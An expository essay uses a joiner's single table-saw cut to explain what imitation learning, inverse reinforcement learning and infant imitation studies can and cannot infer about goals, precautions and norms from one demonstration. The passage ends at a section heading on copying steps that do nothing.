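# What a learner can infer from a single demonstration of a task

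## What does a demonstration show, and what does it leave out?

Learning from demonstration means learning to do a task by watching someone else do it. Children, apprentices and many robots learn this way. Machine learning researchers usually call it imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines as acquiring a way of acting by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A demonstration is one watched or recorded performance of the task, made up of a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. It leaves out the demonstrator's reasons, which a learner will need when the task is slightly different.

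A joiner shows a newcomer one cut on a table saw, a bench with a circular blade standing up through a slot in the top. The board is 25 centimetres long and 10 wide. The joiner puts on glasses, lowers the guard over the blade and switches on the saw. He stands a little to the left of the blade and hums as he works. He moves the board with a push stick, a notched length of wood that keeps his fingers away from the teeth, and guides it along the fence, the rail that sets the width of the cut. Afterwards he switches off the saw, waits for the blade to stop, and brushes the dust from the table. The demonstration takes about a minute and nothing goes wrong.

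### Sorting the acts

Some of the demonstrator's actions served his goal, which was to produce a board 8 centimetres wide. Others were precautions, meant to prevent events that normally don't occur during the demonstration. Some may have followed a norm, a rule about how the job should be done that others in the shop would think it wrong to break, and the rest were habit or accident.

The reasons for most of these acts are written down somewhere. *Table Saws*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, pairs them with hazards. The operator wears eye protection because the blade throws chips, splinters and broken teeth, uses a push stick because hands slip, and stands to the side because of kickback, which happens when the blade catches the wood and hurls it back at the operator. The newcomer has seen only the minute at the saw, and other reasons would explain what happened in it just as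 well.

| What the newcomer sees | The joiner's reason | Another reason that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds the board along the fence | Means to the goal, an 8 cm board | The goal is the thin strip that comes off |
| Puts on glasses | Precaution against flying chips | Means: he cannot read the scale without them |
| Lowers the guard | Precaution against touching the blade | Shop norm, which he ignores at home |
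| Stands to the left | Precaution against kickback | Accident: he was there when he reached for the switch |
| Uses a push stick | Precaution against a slipping hand | Habit, picked up from his own teacher |
| Hums | Habit | Shop norm: it tells others that someone is at the saw |
| Brushes the dust away | Precaution: it keeps his hand off the blade | Shop norm: leave the table clean |

A single act can also have several reasons, or have parts with different reasons. Standing out of the line of the blade is a precaution, but standing to the left of it rather than the right may be chance. Using the push stick protects fingers and is also compulsory. The British Woodworking Federation's machine card, *Rip Saw* (2020), has "MUST" in capitals beside it. *Imitation and Innovation*, a review of how culture passes between generations, separates instrumental skills, which get things done, from social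 conventions. The distinction is useful, but using the push stick belongs in both categories.

People start distinguishing ends from means in a demonstration at an early age. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) in which 12-month-olds copied an adult's action when it was an end in itself and left it out when it was only a means to something else. The infants could tell the difference because the experimenters had arranged the rest of the scene to show it. Someone watching a single cut on a table saw gets much less help from the scene.

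### How engineers write this down

A policy is a rule that maps what a learner observes to what it does. The most direct way to get one from a demonstration is behavioural cloning: train the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. If the joiner met situations s₁, s₂, … and took actions a₁, a₂, …, training adjusts the policy π to make the following sum as small as possible:

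−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each term in the sum is a penalty for one moment of the demonstration, and it grows as the policy gives a lower probability to what the joiner did at that moment. No term represents the joiner's reasons. If the recording includes sound and the robot has a speaker, the policy is penalized as much for leaving out the humming as for leaving out the push stick. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and the data directly reveal the correct action for each situation.

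The other main approach, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from the behaviour to what the demonstrator wanted. It represents the goal as a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, and infers one that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies the rewards and the machine looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write this objective as the expected sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as asking how an expert solves a task versus asking why the expert behaves that way.

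A learner who asks why the joiner made the cut this way will find several answers that fit. One reward function might give points only for producing an 8-centimetre board. A second might also deduct points whenever a hand comes near the teeth, and a third might add points for holding a push stick, whatever the size of the board. The joiner's cut earns the highest possible score under all three. When several explanations fit the same evidence equally well, the problem is called underdetermination, and researchers have proved that a wide range of reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

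Engineers can also state a rule as a constraint, a limit on permitted actions or situations that is separate from the reward function. Within a reward function, a gain can offset a loss. If a hand near the blade loses ten points and a finished board earns twelve, the best policy may put the hand there. A constraint forbids this however large the reward. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a robot to pick up an object by its handle. The robot put the object in the right place but did not pick it up that way, so it met the goal and broke a requirement. A norm differs from a constraint because it exists among people, who can waive it, dispute it or enforce it. Before a programmer can write a norm down as a constraint, somebody has to know what the norm is.

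Learners also differ in how much information they get about the demonstrator's actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "demonstration" only for records that include the actions, and call a record of situations alone "observations". When a person steers a robot arm by remote control, the arm stores the person's commands. A newcomer standing beside the saw gets only part of this information, because he can see the joiner's hands but cannot feel how hard they press the board against the fence.

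### The injury that does not happen

Rules are harder to infer from a single demonstration than goals, because a successful precaution, unlike an achieved goal, leaves no visible result.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates how often these injuries occur. It is a proposed US rule that the agency has since withdrawn (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2025). For 2021, it gives about 30,000 blade injuries treated in emergency departments and about 10 million saws in use, or 29.9 injuries per 10,000 saws. Someone who watched an average saw for that whole year would have had roughly one chance in 330 of seeing such an injury. The risk in any one cut must be far smaller.

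If injuries are rare, one uneventful cut with a push stick gives the newcomer little evidence that the stick prevents them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one cut in 10,000 without a push stick ends in injury, and that the stick either prevents every such injury or does nothing. An uneventful cut with the stick then has probability 1 if the stick works and 0.9999 if it doesn't, so seeing one should multiply the newcomer's odds that the stick works by about 1.0001. A thousand uneventful cuts would multiply the odds by about 1.1, and doubling the odds would take nearly 7,000 cuts.

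The joiner's effort gives the newcomer better evidence than the outcome does. Fetching a push stick takes effort, and people seldom make an effort for nothing. But the newcomer can infer only that the joiner has some reason, which could just as easily be a foreman's orders as the risk of injuring a finger.

Other precautions were in place before the joiner walked up to the machine. A steel plate called the riving knife stands behind the blade. The British safety regulator, HSE, says in *Circular saw bench (Rip saw)* that the knife must sit within 8 millimetres of the blade and that it stops the wood from closing up on the blade and flying out. The joiner never touches the knife during the cut, so a newcomer may not notice it.

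Accident records contain the evidence that a demonstration leaves out. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Circular saw benches* reports that more than 80% of serious accidents with circular saws involve missing or badly adjusted guards, or push sticks left unused. This figure does not give the size of the risk, which would require knowing how often people cut without guards and come to no harm. But it indicates which acts matter for safety, and a learner cannot infer that from one safe cut.

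### The act that is simply absent

Prohibitions are even harder to see. In *Woodworking Machines*, the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety tells table-saw users not to cut freehand, reach over a moving blade or lift the guard while the blade is turning. Its general tips for woodworking machines also warn against wearing gloves near rotating blades, where they can catch, and against trying to free a stalled blade before turning off the power. The joiner obeyed all these rules, but the newcomer could not tell from seeing his bare hands that gloves were prohibited.

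The joiner also did not wear a hat, whistle or cut the board in half. There are countless things he did not do, and only a few of them are forbidden. An omission is informative only when the learner had some reason to expect the act. The same Canadian tips recommend gloves for handling rough wood, because of splinters, so a newcomer who had watched the joiner carry planks in gloves and then take the gloves off at the saw would have reason to wonder why. The brush gives a similar hint if the joiner went to fetch it when he had a hand free.

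Some rules govern who may do a task rather than how it is done. Under the BWF card, only trained and authorised people may use the machine. The newcomer could now repeat every motion, but the cut does not show that the joiner has permission to use the machine or that the newcomer lacks it.

### One demonstration and thousands

Most robots that learn by imitation get far more than one demonstration. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) report that three well-known systems used an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task, and they cite about 8,000 per task for complex work with two arms. Learning from that many demonstrations is a different problem from learning from one, because repetition can show which details vary. If a joiner hums on Monday but not on Tuesday and the boards come out the same, a learner who sees both days can infer that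 the humming is probably not part of the task.

Repeated demonstrations help only if something changes between them, though. *Object Manipulation Learning by Imitation* (2016) describes a robot that watched one person stack two blocks and then reproduced the stack. The robot had learned to put these blocks in roughly the relative position it had seen, and the paper proposes using several demonstrations with different positions. By the same reasoning, a learner who has watched a joiner cut a thousand narrow boards can't be sure how he would cut a wide one. A conscientious joiner is harder to learn from in this respect because he always wears the glasses and uses the guard, so no number of demonstrations can show which of them he would give up, or when.

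A robot that can perform a new task after a single demonstration has usually trained on many other tasks first. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), for example, the network trains on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. It receives the first in full and must predict the actions in the second. Over many tasks, it can learn what tends to stay the same between two performances and what tends to change, and apply this to a new task. The new demonstration then only has to indicate which task is wanted. The paper says that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task". That is plausible when the task is to arrange objects and the robot already knows that family of tasks. It is too strong for the saw, because the newcomer can identify the task (cut this board to 8 centimetres) and still not know the rules.

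Prior knowledge can also come from the engineers. Dreczkowski and colleagues taught a robot 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each by splitting every task into an approach to the object and an interaction with it. In the approach, only the final position matters, so the robot plans its own path. In the interaction, it replays the recorded motion. The engineers therefore decided in advance which parts of a demonstration were essential and which were incidental. This division suits plugging something into a socket, but at a table saw it would discard part of what the joiner did right, because his route to the saw and where he ended up standing kept him out of the line of the blade.

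The newcomer has prior training too, from years of using kitchen knives, getting splinters and dealing with other people's rules. A fair comparison of people with robots has to account for what each had learned before the demonstration.

### What will the newcomer do next?

Two explanations of the same cut can both fit everything that happened but call for different actions in a later situation, called a distinguishing situation. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot benchmark built on such changes of situation. The robot watches a human video and then works in a scene that is identical, is rearranged, has different versions of the same objects, or lacks an object, so that something with another function must replace it. The robot isn't told how much has changed. Zhou, Cai and colleagues see deciding what to preserve as the central difficulty.

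Suppose the newcomer is given a board 40 centimetres wide and a metre long. Two real workplace rules differ on how he should push it through the saw. *Table Saw* (2015), a written procedure from the Canadian health authority Southern Health, bases its rule on width. It calls for the manufacturer's auxiliary fence below 2 inches and a push stick from 2 to 6 inches. From 6 inches upwards, the operator pushes with the right hand until the board clears the table. The BWF card bases its rule on length and requires a push stick for the last 300 millimetres of the cut and for any piece shorter than that. Both rules call for a push stick from start to finish on the joiner's short, narrow board, so the newcomer could not have told from the demonstration which rule applied.

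Or suppose the push stick is missing. If he took its use for a habit, he will use his hand. If he took it for a shop norm, he may ask whether today is an exception. If he understood it as a precaution, he will make another stick from scrap or leave the board alone. To judge what counts as a substitute, he must know what the stick was for. Zhou and colleagues left substitutions out of a few tasks where they would be ill-defined or unsafe, such as handling hazardous liquids. That is sensible in a benchmark, but a learner in a workshop still has to deal with such cases.

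The demonstration doesn't show what to do if the blade jams halfway through the board. *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that a cloned policy may make up actions for situations missing from its demonstrations. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) adds that an early error can carry a robot into situations the demonstrator rarely encountered, where further errors are more likely. A low error on the recorded actions therefore doesn't guarantee success, which according to *Physical AI* (2026) depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. People can be hurt by reaching in. HSE's guidance on cross-cut saws attributes many accidents to operators who intervened while the blade was still under power or running down. The joiner would switch off the saw before touching anything, but the newcomer saw him use the switch only after the board was cut, and would keep pushing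 the board against the jammed blade if he copied that sequence exactly.

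## Why can the goal not be read off from behaviour?

Any finite set of cases fits infinitely many rules. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald found to be green before that date is also grue. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. He favoured "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions and have never used "grue".

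Saul Kripke found a similar puzzle about rules in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing the person has done settles whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5, and Kripke argues that nothing in the person's mind settles it either. On his reading of Wittgenstein, 5 counts as a mistake because other people would reject it. A shop norm works in a similar way, but a newcomer who has watched one correct cut has not seen anyone reject a cut.

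When a joiner cuts a narrow board using a push stick, the cut fits both "use a push stick" and "use a push stick until Friday". Nobody would take the second rule seriously, but the cut also fits "use a push stick on narrow boards", which is a rule in some workshops.

### The rewards that fit

Engineers face this problem when they try to recover a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations (states), the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards worth less the later they arrive. In the simplest version, the learner knows all of this and what the demonstrator would do in every state,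 which is far more than a newcomer learns from one cut.

Write P for the table of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, Pₐ for the same table if he took action a everywhere, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

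(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state, which is the reward there plus the discounted rewards that follow if the demonstrator keeps to his policy. Multiplying by P gives the value he can expect one step later if he follows the policy, and multiplying by Pₐ gives the value he can expect if he takes action a once and then returns to the policy. So the condition requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, would leave him better off.

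If every reward is zero, every value is zero too, so the condition holds for any policy. A joiner who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer cutting the board to doing anything else. Any constant reward c has the same effect, because every state is then worth c/(1 − γ) and no action can change that. Amin and Singh point out that watching the demonstrator in more environments never rules out the zero reward.

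A learner can simply ignore that solution, but others are harder to dismiss. Suppose the board is against the fence, and the joiner can push it with the stick, push it with his hand or leave it uncut. If nothing else affects the reward, the condition requires only that using the stick earn at least as much as either alternative. Rewards of 10 for the stick, 9 for the hand and 5 for leaving the board uncut satisfy it, and so do 10, −1,000 and 5. If the stick goes missing, a learner with the first set of rewards will push the board by hand, while a learner with the second will leave it uncut.

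Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the wide margin comes from the engineer's rule, not the demonstration. A learner that followed this rule would treat the joiner's choice to stand on the left as a strong preference.

Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity from a harmless kind. Doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, leaves behaviour the same in every possible environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the zero reward in it. They use the term experimental unidentifiability when two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would produce different behaviour in another environment, because another experiment could tell the two apart.

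A single demonstration leaves more possible goals open than a whole policy does, because it passes through only some of the states. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid of six white or grey cells in which the demonstrator heads for the top left corner. From his whole policy, a learner can infer that every cell has a negative reward and that grey is enough worse than white to justify a detour. From the one demonstration they show, the learner can infer only that neither colour is worth seeking out and that grey is no better than white, so the two might have the same reward. If the demonstrator had started in the top right corner, that one demonstration would have narrowed the possible rewards as far as the whole policy does. The joiner's narrow board is a similarly poor starting point.

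### Rewards that cancel out

Some reward functions look quite different and still produce identical behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied what an engineer can add to a reward function without changing the best policy. The answer is potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

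γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a joiner moves a board from the rack to the saw table and then cuts it, and the only reward is 10 for the finished cut. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and give "board on the table" a potential of 5 and the other states 0. With shaping, moving the board to the table earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and cutting it earns 10 − 5 = 5. The total, discounted to the start, is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as the 0.9 × 10 = 9 without shaping. The joiner also gains nothing by repeatedly putting boards on the table and taking them off, because taking one off earns −5 a step later, which is discounted to −4.5 and cancels the 4.5.

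The additions cancel in this way along every path, so the total changes only by an amount fixed by the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment. Engineers can use this result to reward a robot for partial progress. It also means that someone watching the joiner cannot tell whether he values a board on the table for its own sake.

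### Assuming how well the demonstrator acts

So far the demonstrator has always taken the best action. Real joiners make mistakes, so a learner needs a model of how they choose actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common models. The first is optimality, which we have assumed so far. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the demonstrator takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. If Q is 2 for using the stick and 1 for using the hand, a joiner with β = 1 uses the stick about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95%. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises his reward plus a bonus for keeping his choices varied.

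A joiner's occasional mistakes help the learner infer how much he prefers one action to another, because he will rarely make the serious ones. If he never erred, the learner could infer only which action he prefers. The learner can also rule out the zero reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that the objection that a constant reward explains any behaviour does not apply to maximum-entropy models. A maximum-entropy demonstrator who cared about nothing would act at random, and would not reach for the stick every time.

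Plenty remains open even so. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit. Leaving out its time indices, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where π is the observed policy, E is the average over the possible next states, and ν can be any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives another reward that fits the same policy. The paper narrows the choice by preferring rewards with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works instead with the whole set of rewards that fit.

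In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined under each of the three models. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, a learner with unlimited data can recover the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

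The saw example shows why redistribution matters. Suppose again that one hand-fed cut in 10,000 ends in injury. One joiner gives a safe cut 10 points and an injury −10,000, so cutting by hand is worth 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = 8.999 on average. A second joiner doesn't mind injury but slightly dislikes cutting by hand, and gives it 8.999 whether or not it causes an injury. If a cut with the stick is worth 9.5 to both, they will always behave identically at this saw, even though the first uses the stick to avoid injury and the second uses it out of a mild dislike of cutting by hand.

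The difference does no harm as long as the learner works at the same saw. Skalse and Abate proved that under the two noisy models, all the rewards consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour rank policies in the same order, provided the environment and the discount factor don't change. Under the optimality model, the learner can recover the best policies but generally not the ranking of the rest, so it may not know which second-best option to fall back on. It can recover the best policies only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. If standing on either side of the blade works equally well but the joiner always stands to the left, the learner may wrongly conclude that standing to the right is worse.

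Suppose both joiners now move to a worn-out saw with no stick, where one hand-fed cut in 1,000 ends in injury. Leaving the board uncut is worth 5 to each of them. For the joiner who fears injury, the value of cutting by hand drops to 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01, so he leaves the board uncut. The other still gets 8.999 from cutting by hand, so he does it. Skalse and Abate prove in general that, under all three models, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour in another where actions have even slightly different effects. The same is true if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions make a difference.

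Small errors in the model of the demonstrator can do similar damage. A joiner who doesn't change a dull blade may be patient and care little about a clean edge, or he may care a good deal about the edge but be in a hurry. A learner who misjudges his patience will misjudge what he wants. Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that if the learner has the discount factor or the effects of actions even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed. At 0.5, the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. The two noisy models are robust to a wrong guess about how noisy the demonstrator is, but the optimality model is not robust to any error.

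These theorems establish that some reward compatible with the data goes badly wrong, but not how often a sensible learner would pick it. Skalse and Abate make the same point about a related result on small changes in the observed policy. Its proof shows a problem only for demonstrators who are very nearly indifferent to everything, and such people are rare. On the other hand, the theorems assume unlimited data, and the newcomer has only a minute's worth.

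### Wanting one thing and planning badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both a demonstrator's goal and his competence from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy, so any pair (p, R) that produces it is a possible explanation.

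For any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them, namely one that produces this policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that always fit:

- a planner that ignores rewards and just produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes and 0 for every other action;
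- a planner that takes whichever action pays least at once, with the negative of that reward.

More disturbingly, any sensible explanation of behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. The joiner's behaviour fits a man who wants to keep his fingers and is good at getting what he wants, but it also fits one who wants to lose them and reliably chooses the worst means. Watching him in other workshops won't help, because the argument holds even if the learner knows his complete policy.

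The three odd pairs are among the simplest explanations available, so the usual remedy of preferring the simplest does not reliably exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits is a short step that yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd pairs can be built from the policy in a few short steps, so none is much more complex than the policy. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the original.

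Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than the shortest possible one. They note that a proper description of the person's biases would have to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with themselves from one day to the next.

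Reviewers for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) questioned several of these points in the submitted version. One complained that the paper involved no human subjects and offered little evidence for its strong claims. Another thought the central insight was important but noted that the comparison of lengths held only up to a constant, which the paper did not bound. If the constant is large, "among the simplest" covers an enormous number of explanations. The same reviewer thought the opening theorem, on how badly a learner can do without assumptions about the planner, added little to earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. After reading the authors' reply, this reviewer accepted the argument that sensible explanations are complex and raised the paper's score.

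The worry about the constant is real. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. They rule such languages out as unreasonable. Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty, since in a language that has "grue" as a basic word, "green" needs a date in its definition. But the mirror-image result is the hardest part of the argument to rebut, because it does not depend on the conjecture and requires only that the language have a short way to write a minus sign.

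A more practical reply is that people constantly infer each other's goals and largely agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Asking the joiner doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour, and a man who always chose the worst means to his ends might misreport them. The assumption required may be modest. Assuming that experienced joiners are usually competent at protecting their fingers is enough to rule out the mirror image. But Skalse and Abate's results show that an assumption good enough to rule out absurdities may still be too rough to get the details right.

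Whether the difference between the two explanations matters also depends on what the learner will use the answer for. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the argument, notes that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or copy the joiner can likewise use either explanation of him, but someone who wants to help him needs to know which is right, because he should be handed the push stick under one and have it hidden from him under the other.

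### Putting numbers on the saw

A newcomer can make progress if he starts with assumptions, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose he considers three possibilities: the stick is optional, the joiner always uses it, or the joiner uses it only for narrow boards. Before the demonstration, he assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. He also assumes that a joiner who regards the stick as optional picks it up 30% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

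He then sees one narrow board cut with the stick. He uses Bayes' rule to multiply each probability by the chance of seeing this if the hypothesis were true, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. He divides each result by their total, 0.65, so that they add up to 1 again. Next he sees a wide board cut without the stick and repeats the calculation.

| Hypothesis | At first | After a narrow cut with the stick | After a wide cut without it |
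|---|---|---|---|
| Stick optional | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Stick always | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Stick for narrow boards only | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

After the first cut, the newcomer has good reason to doubt that the stick is optional. But the odds of "always" to "narrow boards only" are still 2 to 3, because both predicted exactly what he saw. Four more narrow cuts with the stick would lower the probability of "optional" to about 0.002 and leave the other two at 0.40 and 0.60, still 2 to 3. This doesn't matter until he has a wide board to cut. Seeing the joiner cut a wide board without the stick would rule out "always".

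The result of the calculation depends on which hypotheses the newcomer listed. If the narrow board was also short and the wide one long, "use the stick only for short boards" fits both cuts perfectly, but it can never gain any probability because he didn't list it. He would need to see a wide, short board being cut to tell this rule from one based on width.

The newcomer's view of the joiner matters just as much. The zero in the last column is correct only if a joiner with a rule never breaks it. If the newcomer instead believes that this joiner forgets the stick half the time when his rule calls for it, the same two cuts give 0.34 for "optional", 0.16 for "always" and 0.49 for "narrow boards only". A rule that the second cut had ruled out is now possible again, although only the newcomer's opinion of the joiner's reliability has changed. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's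 problem.

### Watching in more than one setting

The wide board helped because it put the joiner in a new situation. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied how much a learner can infer from a series of such situations. They divide the demonstrator's reward into a part that belongs to the task, which the learner knows, and a standing part that the person brings to every task, such as concern for health or for moral and legal principles. Their example is a car that achieves the task's goal by parking successfully but violates the standing part by boxing in its neighbours. No single task can identify the standing part, because infinitely many versions of it would produce the same behaviour in that task.

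If the learner may choose the tasks, however, it can find the standing part quickly by offering the joiner a bonus for doing something he dislikes. If he refuses 10 points and accepts 20, the learner offers 15, and it keeps halving the gap in this way. If every standing reward lies between −1 and 1, ten rounds fix each one to within about a thousandth. The number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. However, a demonstration here reveals what the person does from every starting state, so it contains far more information than one watched cut. The method also relies on the person acting optimally, so it would not detect the joiner who wants to lose his fingers and plans badly. Some offers should not be made at all because they are dangerous, such as a bonus for cutting without a push stick.

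A learner can sometimes manage with less control. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if demonstrators keep their choices varied, as in the maximum-entropy model, a learner can recover the reward up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments, or from two different discount factors in the same environment. Skalse and Abate point out that the proof assumes rewards depend on the state and the action but not on the state that follows. The joiner who fears injury breaks that assumption, unless the engineer makes "injured" a state with its own reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework for combining such evidence, in which one source can remove ambiguity that another leaves.

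Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a way of doing each job, and the person demonstrates the right way only if the proposal is bad enough. If the same job keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without knowing the reasons behind it. If the jobs vary, it will make mistakes, but the total is at most roughly proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features that the reward depends on and ε is the largest loss the person will overlook. With ten features and a tolerance of one hundredth, this comes to about 690, before multiplying by a constant. The model assumes that the person checks each proposal before it can do any harm, so a bad one leads only to another demonstration. Someone learning to use a saw alone may have no one to check their plan.

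## What do people take from seeing an action once?

People seldom consider every goal that would fit an action they have just seen. A child who watches an adult use an unfamiliar object usually settles on one interpretation at once and acts on it. To find out which one, psychologists change a detail of the demonstration, or have someone else do the task differently, and record what the child does next. Depending on the details, children may finish what the adult was trying to do, copy the adult's movements whether or not they are useful, or treat the adult's way of doing the task as a rule for everyone.

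### Finishing what the adult started

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff tested whether infants could recognise a goal that they never saw anyone achieve. An adult tried to pull apart a small wooden dumbbell, but one hand kept slipping off the end. The adult also failed at tasks with four other objects. Forty 18-month-olds were divided into four groups: one saw these failures, one saw the adult succeed, one saw the adult handle the objects without attempting the tasks, and one saw no demonstration. Infants who had seen only failures produced the intended results about as often as those who had seen successes, and much more often than the other two groups. Copying the failed movements would not have produced those results.

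In a second experiment, a machine with pincers made the same slipping movements. Infants who watched a person fail were six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart as infants who watched the machine.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) suggested a simpler explanation. A failed attempt also draws attention to the parts that matter, so an infant might discover the result without thinking about what the adult wanted. This doesn't easily explain the results with the machine, which drew attention to the same parts, although infants may have found the machine too strange to learn from.

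Older children can use an unfinished demonstration to solve a problem they couldn't solve on their own. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017) gave 208 French and Serbian children aged 5 to 12 a straight pipe cleaner, a piece of string and one minute to lift a small bucket out of a narrow jar. Only 67 thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook. The rest watched an adult make a hook without using it, and most of them then got the bucket out. The experimenter had already told them the goal, so they had to infer only what the hook was for.

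Knowing the goal can also help a learner explain odd behaviour. An adult who sees a joiner with his arms full close a drawer with his hip doesn't conclude that drawers should be closed that way. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, argued that 14-month-olds reason similarly. Infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. For 14 of them, she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, while for the other 13 her hands lay free on the table. Of the infants who had seen her hands free, 69% used their own heads on the lamp, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. On this interpretation, the infants inferred that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use her head, whereas one holding a blanket had no better option. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) cite the study as evidence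 that infants treat the same behaviour as a means or as an end in itself, depending on the context.

The infants may have been doing something simpler. Paulus and colleagues (2011) noted that an infant has to lean on its hands to get its forehead down to a lamp. Infants could therefore match the movement of the adult with her hands on the table, but not that of the adult in the blanket. The researchers tested 95 infants of the same age in five conditions, varying how easily infants could match the movement and how sensible it looked, and found that ease of matching mattered more. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket distracted the infants, and they reversed the original pattern by changing how conspicuous the surroundings were. By contrast, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) found that 14-month-olds copied unusual methods only when the adult had addressed them during the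 demonstration.

The head-touch results are therefore weak evidence that one-year-olds work out why somebody chose an odd method. There is better evidence that they make a cruder distinction, between intentional and accidental acts. Rakoczy and colleagues report that infants of 14 to 18 months copy intentional acts more than similar-looking accidental ones.

### Copying steps that do nothing

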